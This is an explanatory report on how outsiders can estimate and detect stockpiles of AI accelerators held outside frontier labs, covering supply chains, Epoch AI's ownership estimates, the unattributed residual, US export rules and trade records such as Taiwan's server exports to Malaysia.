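# Detecting stockpiles of AI accelerators held outside the frontier labs

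## What is a stockpile of AI accelerators, and who outside the frontier labs could hold one?

AI accelerators are chips built to do the calculations that AI models require. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) make up most of the world's supply, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same kind of work. The heaviest users are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cloud companies, state-backed projects, research institutes and ordinary firms also buy these chips, and some buy very large numbers of them.

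A stockpile of AI accelerators can be an idle stock or a concentrated holding. An idle stock is a set of chips that a holder has received but not yet installed and switched on. A concentrated holding is a large number of chips under one owner's control, whether or not they are in use. Either is a hidden stock if an observer does not know its owner, location or size.

Running clusters and idle stockpiles leave different traces. A GB300 rack, Nvidia's liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs, can require up to 142 kilowatts, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks and draw close to 200 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection, cooling plant and building. In a warehouse, the same racks draw no power, and the remaining evidence is mostly paperwork such as orders, invoices, customs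 entries and storage contracts. Remote location checks also work less well when a chip is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing a chip's replies to servers at known places offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. Observers can therefore often locate a running cluster but struggle to identify its owner. With an idle stockpile, they may know the buyer from an invoice but not where the chips are stored.

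### Adding up unlike chips

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit rate instead. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two holdings with the same H100e figure can suit different tasks.

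The boundary of the category is also unclear, because gaming and workstation GPUs can do some AI work. A count of data-centre accelerators alone would miss them. Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million such Nvidia cards for AI work, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The cards comply with US export controls and cannot compete with Huawei's best chips, but they can handle simpler jobs such as prefilling, when a model reads its prompt.

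### From factory to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a fabricator makes it on silicon wafers, and a packaging and test company (which may be a separate contractor) turns the wafers into working parts. Most chips then go into servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from there to the end customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server assemblers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others from resellers. The resellers are numerous, small and spread across the world, and they get their stock from a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.

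Ownership can change hands at each of these steps. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which Epoch points out may be an assembler with weeks of work still to do. Epoch's headline figures exclude chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. When the final customer takes ownership depends on the contract. According to Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor*, Amazon generally took ownership of finished racks when they reached its data centres, but under a new arrangement it accepts and pays for some of them earlier in the supply chain. A chip recorded as sold may therefore be on an assembler's floor, in a distributor's depot, with a reseller or in the final customer's warehouse, which does not necessarily mean that anyone is hoarding it.

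Avellar and Grunewald write that, under US law, Nvidia and the assemblers are not liable for what a reseller later does with the chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Foreign resellers remain liable, but tracing the chips through their records may be impractical without help from their governments.

### Who holds accelerators

Nvidia's accounts show roughly how its sales are divided among types of buyer. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data-centre customers, with $60.1 billion coming from "Hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and enterprises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defined hyperscale as public clouds plus the largest consumer internet companies. Sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises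 had grown by 195% in a year, against 71% for hyperscale customers.

Companies can move between the groups. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed, and restated its earlier sales figures to match. Comparing the new table with the earlier one shows that this company accounted for about $8.4 billion of sales in one quarter and $5.2 billion in the next. A published total can therefore include a buyer of that size without outsiders learning its name.

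The large cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch judges that the next most important owners are probably the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity by its count. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda.

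State-backed projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", accounted for around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than governments appear to own most of these chips, so the name is somewhat misleading, and a national project may also be a neocloud. Research bodies such as the US national laboratories run large GPU clusters for scientific simulation as well as AI. Ordinary companies buy their own accelerators for control or data privacy.

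Chinese internet companies are a separate group because two governments restrict which chips they can get. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing a source, that several of them had each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in recent months, while about 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong. Epoch's "China" category refers to companies based in mainland China and does not imply state ownership.

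Brokers and resellers usually hold chips for a short time before reselling them, though a broker who expects prices to rise has reason to wait. Investors can own accelerators without running them. A data centre's developer or outside financiers may share ownership with the technology company through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold one set of assets). Lenders may have a claim on the hardware as collateral.

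The holdings of military and intelligence users are the hardest to estimate from public figures. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, listed "air-gap" data centres among the company's markets beyond the hyperscalers. An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, which suits classified work. But banks and manufacturers with secrets to protect may also want such sites, so the label does not identify a military buyer.

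### Owner and user

Several companies on this list own a frontier lab or rent computing capacity to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, the highest median estimate for any lab, and Anthropic about 1.19 million, though both own very little of the hardware they use. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is roughly 1.58 million, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its fleet between the lab, its other products and its cloud customers.

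Each block of chips therefore needs two names attached to it. The table below gives them for the main boundary cases, following Epoch's descriptions.

| Owner | Who uses the chips | Place of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, Google's other products, cloud customers including Anthropic | Owner contains a frontier lab |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs, advertising and content recommendation | Owner contains a frontier lab |
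| SpaceX | Its own lab SpaceXAI, with Anthropic and Google as tenants | Owner contains a frontier lab |
| Amazon | Anthropic, other cloud customers, Amazon's own models and products | Outside the labs by ownership, partly inside by use |
| Oracle | OpenAI and other cloud customers | Outside the labs by ownership, partly inside by use |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Meta and other customers | Outside the labs by ownership, partly inside by use |

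Google, Meta and SpaceX therefore count as lab owners, even though a large part of what Google and Meta own serves search, advertising or outside customers. Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave hold chips outside the labs, and a hall of their servers under contract to OpenAI or Anthropic is a concentrated holding with a well-known use. Epoch AI similarly credits rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it. It assigns ownership informally, by control, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. Control is the more practical test. Oracle, for example, leases its data centres but buys the computing equipment inside them, as Epoch notes.

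American regulators have recently had to draw the same distinction. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in a third country never takes delivery of a chip, so controls on shipments alone do not stop it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses, issued a rule in November 2026 to close that route (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for controlled chips when a party knows that they are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s at their published speed. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if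 their use changes, even if their owner and location stay the same.

### Reasons to hold chips, and the cost of holding them

Fear of a ban is the most obvious motive for buying ahead of need. The United States barred sales of the H200 to China, then in 2025 let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then held back approval for large-scale imports. The BIS rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect three days after the agency filed it for public inspection. Buyers who wait for such a rule to appear therefore have almost no time to order.

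Companies that face no threat of a ban may also stockpile because chips are scarce. A cloud company that waits to order until its building is ready may miss its delivery slot. Amazon began paying for racks before they were installed because it had to compete harder for Nvidia's GPUs, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason*.

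Chips bought early then sit idle when there isn't enough electricity to run them. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will fall 32 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028. It also cites an estimate by one commentator, the AI-boom critic Ed Zitron, that $200–300 billion of chips may be in storage or without power across the industry. At the latest rate, that would equal Nvidia's data-centre revenue for two to three quarters.

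A holder may also stockpile chips to resell them later at a higher price, or to hide its capacity from rivals and governments. It may have a lawful reason for secrecy, such as keeping a product plan from competitors, but secrecy can also help conceal diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country other than the declared or authorised one. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

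The cost of waiting weighs against all of these. Chips lose value as faster generations arrive, and an unpowered chip earns nothing. If a company writes off $5 billion of servers evenly over five years, each idle month costs it about $83 million, before interest and storage. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, so a buyer who stores the previous generation for a year can expect to compete against large numbers of better machines.

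That argument assumes that newer chips are freely available. In mainland China, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. This is a single source's account of asking prices in an unofficial market, but it suggests that trade restrictions can make old chips worth keeping. Stored chips then gain value in the places where export officials most want to find them.

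### Why outsiders want to know

Computing capacity matters militarily and strategically because it limits how many large models a state or company can train and run. Epoch estimates that a lab with one million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. A tenth of that capacity would still support a few, so a government that misjudges a rival's stock by 100,000 H100e has made a significant error.

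Export officials have a narrower interest in whether chips stayed with the authorised buyer, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for finding out. Avellar and Grunewald add that diverted chips are hard to trace or reclaim and would complicate any future international agreement on AI. If states agreed to limit training, for example, a party with an undeclared warehouse of accelerators could install them and exceed the limit faster than the others could respond.

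Market power is a concern even within a single country. A company that buys more scarce chips than it can use keeps them from competitors, whether or not it intends to. The supplier's conduct matters too. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia increased its financing of smaller cloud companies in the hope of reducing a growing inventory. Zitron accuses Nvidia of "channel stuffing", or pushing customers to take more than they need. TechRadar urges considerable caution about that theory, and Amazon's plan with Nvidia to deploy two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028 points to real demand.

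Most large holdings are lawful. US controls apply to exports, destinations and certain uses, so a domestic company may generally buy any number of accelerators and store them unused. A search that flagged holdings by size alone would mostly find cloud companies waiting for enough electricity to run their chips.

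## How much of the world's AI compute can be traced to an owner?

By Epoch AI's estimates, about 78% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 belonged to named companies. Just over 5% belonged to Chinese customers whom public estimates treat as one group, and about 17% had no named owner. Epoch's researchers estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then subtract those they can assign to known buyers to get the unattributed residual. Nobody counts actual chips at any stage, so the residual reflects errors in the earlier steps as well as the holdings of unknown buyers.

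### Estimating total sales

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates the number from revenue. Epoch takes Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, leaving out networking equipment, and splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price. Its price ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, come mostly from press and analyst reports.

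Epoch can test the result against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips as usually counted. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Epoch has not resolved the 15% shortfall in Blackwell, but the model may credit too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high.

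Epoch uses different methods for other chip designers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Epoch estimates that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, and calculates a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Epoch relies on Amazon's statement that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates.

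Most of the resulting 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The total omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch believes that these and other untracked designs together make up less than 10% of the world's stock. The total still includes retired chips.

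### Assigning chips to buyers

Nvidia's statements about its customers are the main evidence for who bought its chips, but the customer categories have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership compares the statements quarter by quarter. In the first half of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group made up of those four and Meta. Including Meta would have raised the earlier figure to about 60%, so the five companies' share had fallen. Epoch put it at 53% for the later quarter.

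Nvidia also lists its largest customers in its regulatory filings, without naming them. These are mostly direct customers, including server assemblers, so the lists are little help in identifying who ends up with the chips. For example, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe. Even Nvidia has to infer where some of its chips go, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

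Epoch uses financial analysts' estimates to divide the hyperscalers' total among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta. Epoch averages the estimates and converts them to shares of data-centre revenue, which gives Microsoft about 21% and Meta 11%.

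It then compares these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen that year. That seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity, so Epoch raised the 11% to about 13%. The comparison works less well for Google, which also spends heavily on its own chips, and for Amazon, whose capital budget also pays for retail warehouses.

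Analysts cover Oracle less closely, so Epoch relies more on the company's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's. Oracle has said that the "vast majority" of this spending goes on computing equipment. Epoch therefore estimates that Oracle accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's 2025 chip sales, or just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters. Oracle's largest project, at Abilene in Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. One site could plausibly hold half of the company's purchases, so this is consistent with Epoch's estimate but does not prove it.

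The largest buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is slightly higher than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the number of chips they get per dollar is (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times the market average. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this factor is about 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch raises its hyperscaler counts accordingly.

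Epoch combines these inputs by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as a chip's price or Microsoft's share of sales, from a range the researchers chose. It calculates each owner's holdings from those values and repeats the process many times. Epoch publishes the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as its interval. The simulation covers only the uncertainty the researchers put into it, so more draws will not correct for a buyer they left out or a category they misread.

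Epoch AI estimates by this method that the five hyperscalers together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also judges that the five AI developers with the most computing capacity together probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

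The ownership shares are also going out of date quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch estimates that designers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would sell about 25 million in 2026, more than the stock that the ownership shares cover.

### Reconstructing CoreWeave's fleet

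CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses enough for outsiders to estimate its fleet without relying on Nvidia's customer figures. At the end of 2023 it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity. A year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. The increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts works out to 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment. That is close to the 1,454 watts Epoch separately estimates from the H100's server specifications, which suggests that nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s.

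In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts but still reported its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850. That increase could power about 333,000 H100s or, at Epoch's figure of 2,258 watts each, 217,000 of the newer B300s, so the number of GPUs added depends on the mix of chips. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's customers outside China, after a delay for installation. Its 10,000 simulation runs gave a range of 237,000 to 258,000 GPUs added. This range is probably too narrow, because the simulation does not allow for CoreWeave choosing a different mix from other customers.

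CoreWeave's estimated running fleet is about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. Epoch checks this against the company's 2025 revenue. Assuming rents of $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwell, with customers renting 80% of the available hours, Epoch calculates revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match is encouraging but depends on the assumptions. At 70% use, the same fleet would earn about $4.3 billion. A second check assumes that CoreWeave has as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene. For CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, that gives 734,000 H100e.

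Neither check would reveal chips in a warehouse. To account for them, Epoch adds an estimate of what CoreWeave would have bought in advance for early 2026, which raises the total to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch describes the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals rise by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100e, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.

Epoch reasons that CoreWeave would not leave billions of dollars of chips idle, so its allowance assumes that the company buys chips about five weeks before it can power them. That is reasonable for a company that makes its money by renting out chips, but applying the same assumption to a buyer that wanted a reserve would leave the stockpile out of the estimate.

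### What remains after subtraction

Epoch estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia computing capacity and that SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, owns at least 3%. CoreWeave owns a further share, and roughly a quarter of the total belongs to other owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to give figures for all makes of chip. Of 20.2 million "chips", it counts 15.7 million as traced to an owning company, 1.12 million as Chinese and 3.36 million as belonging to others.

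These figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), not chips. Applying Epoch's 71% share to its cumulative total of about 20.2 million H100e gives 14.3 million, and adding 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave gives the traced figure of 15.7 million. The Chinese total cannot be a chip count either, because Epoch estimates that Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, which is more than that total. Those Ascends come to about 710,000 H100e, and China's official purchases from Nvidia add about 400,000.

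Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But they estimated the million by judgement, without going through the owners one by one. The bound also depends on the 15.7 million containing no hidden stock, although Epoch assigned most of it by estimated shares.

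Some of the residual has publicly known owners. Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, and Epoch lists it under "Other" in its charts. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers are also mostly outside the named group. Nvidia says they are primarily in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia capacity it cannot assign.

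That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with a third-party estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing capacity, those 15 companies own at most about 0.85 million H100e of the 3.36 million. Tesla accounts for another 0.12 million. Chips smuggled into China account for between 0.3 and 1.6 million on Epoch's estimate, which assumes that they did not come from the largest customers. Even if the 15 neoclouds own the full 0.85 million, between 0.8 and 2.1 million H100e remain unexplained. Smaller neoclouds, neoclouds in other regions, ordinary companies and research institutes might own all of it, but no breakdown has been published.

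An accounting error can enlarge the residual even if no one buys a chip. An error in April 2026 inflated both Epoch AI's "Other" category and its world total by about 1 million H100e, because Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", according to its *Changelog* (2026). The error was about as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. It probably also explains why Epoch had earlier put the five largest companies' share at about two-thirds, since adding 1 million H100e to the total lowers their share from 71% to about 68%.

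Other revisions have changed the world total but not the residual. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales records a cut in the Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips, after Amazon disclosed a figure. An earlier revision raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. Epoch assigns all of these chips to Amazon and Google, so the corrections changed only those companies' holdings. Errors in the estimates of Nvidia's sales or its customers' shares do affect the residual, and they are proportionally larger there. If the estimate of the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia capacity were two percentage points too low, the quarter left to other owners would be about 8% too large. Errors of this kind limit how small a hidden stock the accounts could reveal.

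The residual therefore measures what outsiders do not know, and hoarded chips are only one thing it might contain. Idle chips can also be in the part that Epoch has traced, depending on the evidence it uses for each owner. For instance, Epoch estimates Amazon's Nvidia holdings from sales, so Amazon's undeployed racks count as Amazon's.

| Owner | Main evidence | Where a chip appears if delivered but not switched on |
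|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' Nvidia chips | Shares of Nvidia's revenue | With the hyperscaler |
| Google's TPUs | Broadcom's revenue | With Google |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | Amazon's statement that chips had "landed" | With Amazon if this meant delivered; otherwise missing from the total |
| xAI | Capacity of its data centres | Mostly in the residual |
| CoreWeave | Reported megawatts, plus an allowance for early purchases | With CoreWeave up to the allowance, then in the residual |
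| Official Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips | Mainly sales of models made for China | With China as a group |

### Shared ownership and foreign sites

Epoch assigns each block of chips to one company, even where several have a stake. It credits xAI with all of Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis that xAI owns jointly with outside investors. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have joint owners, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, while Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment and OpenAI uses it. A search of property records would therefore identify neither the chips' owner nor their user. Adding up the companies' announcements could also count the same chips two or three times.

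Direct purchases by the labs will soon make chip ownership even harder to trace. Through 2025 Epoch could assign every TPU to Google, but Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom. The apparent delivery target for 2026 is one gigawatt, or about 600,000 TPUs. Epoch expects Anthropic to own between 10% and 20% of that year's production. If researchers kept assigning every TPU to Google, they would credit a frontier lab's chips to a cloud company, an error they could not detect from the total.

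Knowing who owns the chips does not tell us where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, though it was never meant to include smaller sites. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and the ownership figures do not break down their chips by country. The total for China also excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as the chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle, which are reportedly outside China.

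A known buyer may not have all the chips it bought. Epoch cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the rest may have gone to China. An ownership estimate based on sales would not reveal such a gap, because it counts the chips Megaspeed bought whether or not they are still in its data centres.

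### Stocks of dies and memory

A country or company can also stockpile the parts of an accelerator. The main ones are logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside them. Epoch's totals don't include these parts until a packaging company has joined them into an accelerator. The finished accelerators then appear as new chips, even if the holder acquired the parts years earlier.

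Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on imported high-bandwidth memory and on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its Ascend chips, so anyone estimating its output has to decide how many chips were made with imported parts. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascends and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, about three-quarters of the 800,000 chips Epoch estimates contained imported parts, some of which may have come from stockpiles.

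Continued production after an import ban therefore doesn't show where Huawei is getting its dies. Huawei could be using up old dies, obtaining new ones despite the ban, or making more at home. The number of accelerators a stockpile can yield also depends on whether dies or memory are scarcer. A million dies with enough memory for 300,000 accelerators can yield only 300,000. An outside estimate would need to count both dies and memory and subtract those already used.

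These parts are easier to track because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only producers of HBM and describe TSMC as dominant in the advanced packaging that frontier chips need. But estimates of TSMC's output differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components gives wafer counts for its 3-nanometre process that are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch's use of a single price of $20,000 per wafer may explain part of the gap. A stockpile of dies smaller than this gap could be hard to detect from production estimates.

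Finished chips that a designer has not yet sold raise a similar problem. Epoch's totals leave out $21 billion of Nvidia inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales. For Huawei, Epoch assumes that customers bought everything the company made, but warns that this may be wrong. Its estimates would therefore count any unsold Ascends as owned by Chinese customers. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes both its production and its sales. It made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its unsold stock grew by about 10,000.

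## What do trade and shipment records show about where chips go?

Sales estimates suggest who bought an accelerator but rarely where it went. Trade records can show part of the route. Nvidia has most of its chips made and packaged in Taiwan, so most cross at least one border before use. Each crossing normally leaves a customs declaration and a transport document. Outsiders can read some of these, but they usually can't track a chip after it clears customs.

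### The records and who can see them

Customs agencies publish the monthly value of trade by product code and partner country, without naming the companies involved. Company names appear in importers' customs declarations and in bills of lading, the receipts that carriers issue for cargo. Some governments release these documents, and firms such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data sell searchable copies. American exporters also file an electronic declaration for most high-value shipments. Export-control investigators can search these filings, but US law keeps them confidential, so the public sees only totals.

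| Record | Who can use it | How soon it appears | How finely it describes the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs statistics | Anyone | Weeks for national monthly figures; a year or more for harmonised world tables | Value by product code and partner country |
| Bills of lading | The parties and customs; the public in some countries | Days to weeks where public | Sender, recipient and a free-text description |
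| Commercial shipment databases | Subscribers | Weeks to months, depending on the country | Company, date and value, sometimes the chip model |
| US export filings | The exporter and government agencies | Usually before departure | Exporter, foreign recipient, value, product code and export-control category |

The US filings cover only goods that leave the United States. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no US filing, even though American re-export rules may apply. Commerce Department investigators looking into sales to the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

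Product codes are too broad for counting accelerators. Nearly all trading countries use the Harmonized System, which gives each type of product a six-digit code. An accelerator can fall under integrated circuits when it is a bare packaged chip, under computer parts when on a board, and under computers when inside a server. The same codes cover memory chips, laptops and ordinary servers. Exports under the codes closest to AI hardware totalled $1.55 trillion in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026). One per cent of that would have bought about 500,000 H100s at the time, so a very large stockpile could go unnoticed in the total.

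The figures do not subtract re-exports, so the same chip may also be counted several times, first as a component and later inside a server. The world tables group Taiwan, the most important exporter of these goods, under "Other Asia". Federal Reserve (2026) staff compiled a more current monthly series of AI-related imports, but it still measures a category of goods and does not include buyers' names.

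Some shipment records name the chips being shipped. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, searched export data and found six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which at $30,000 per chip would be perhaps 450 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so searches by chip name appear to find around one in a thousand. C4ADS counts only chips that the records name explicitly and expects the true volume to be much larger.

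Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some entries in the trade data lacked weights or freight and insurance values, or gave import values in round numbers. Such entries justify a closer look, but careless paperwork is common. Chips also cross borders for testing, sometimes more than once, so a shipment through Vietnam is weak evidence of anything by itself.

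### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to official figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Buyers were hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned US limit on chip exports to most countries, could take effect, so the March 2025 figure probably includes orders that would otherwise have come later.

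Malaysia was building data centres quickly enough to use a shipment of that size. Megaspeed's recorded imports averaged about $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. At that price, $1.87 billion would buy about 55,000 GPUs, which would need 80 to 125 megawatts based on Epoch's power figures for the H100 and the B300. Malaysia had about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

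One month of imports at the March 2025 level would therefore use 6% to 9% of Malaysia's later data-centre capacity, which is unremarkable during a building boom. A full year at that rate would need 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as all the country's data centres combined, including those that do no AI work. Imports sustained at that rate would be hard to explain by local installation alone. The calculation treats every exported computer as an AI server, so it overstates the power needed.

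Export rules can also lower the trade figures. After the United States tightened its licensing rules on 19 November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A fall in Taiwan's exports after that date could reflect this pause, so it would be weak evidence of whether Malaysian buyers already had more chips than they could use.

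Even chips that stay in Malaysia may serve users elsewhere. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysian rules do not require operators to name their end users. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies would get about 24% of their computing capacity from data centres abroad by the end of 2026. Three-quarters of those centres were in South-East Asia. The institute cautioned that this capacity is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

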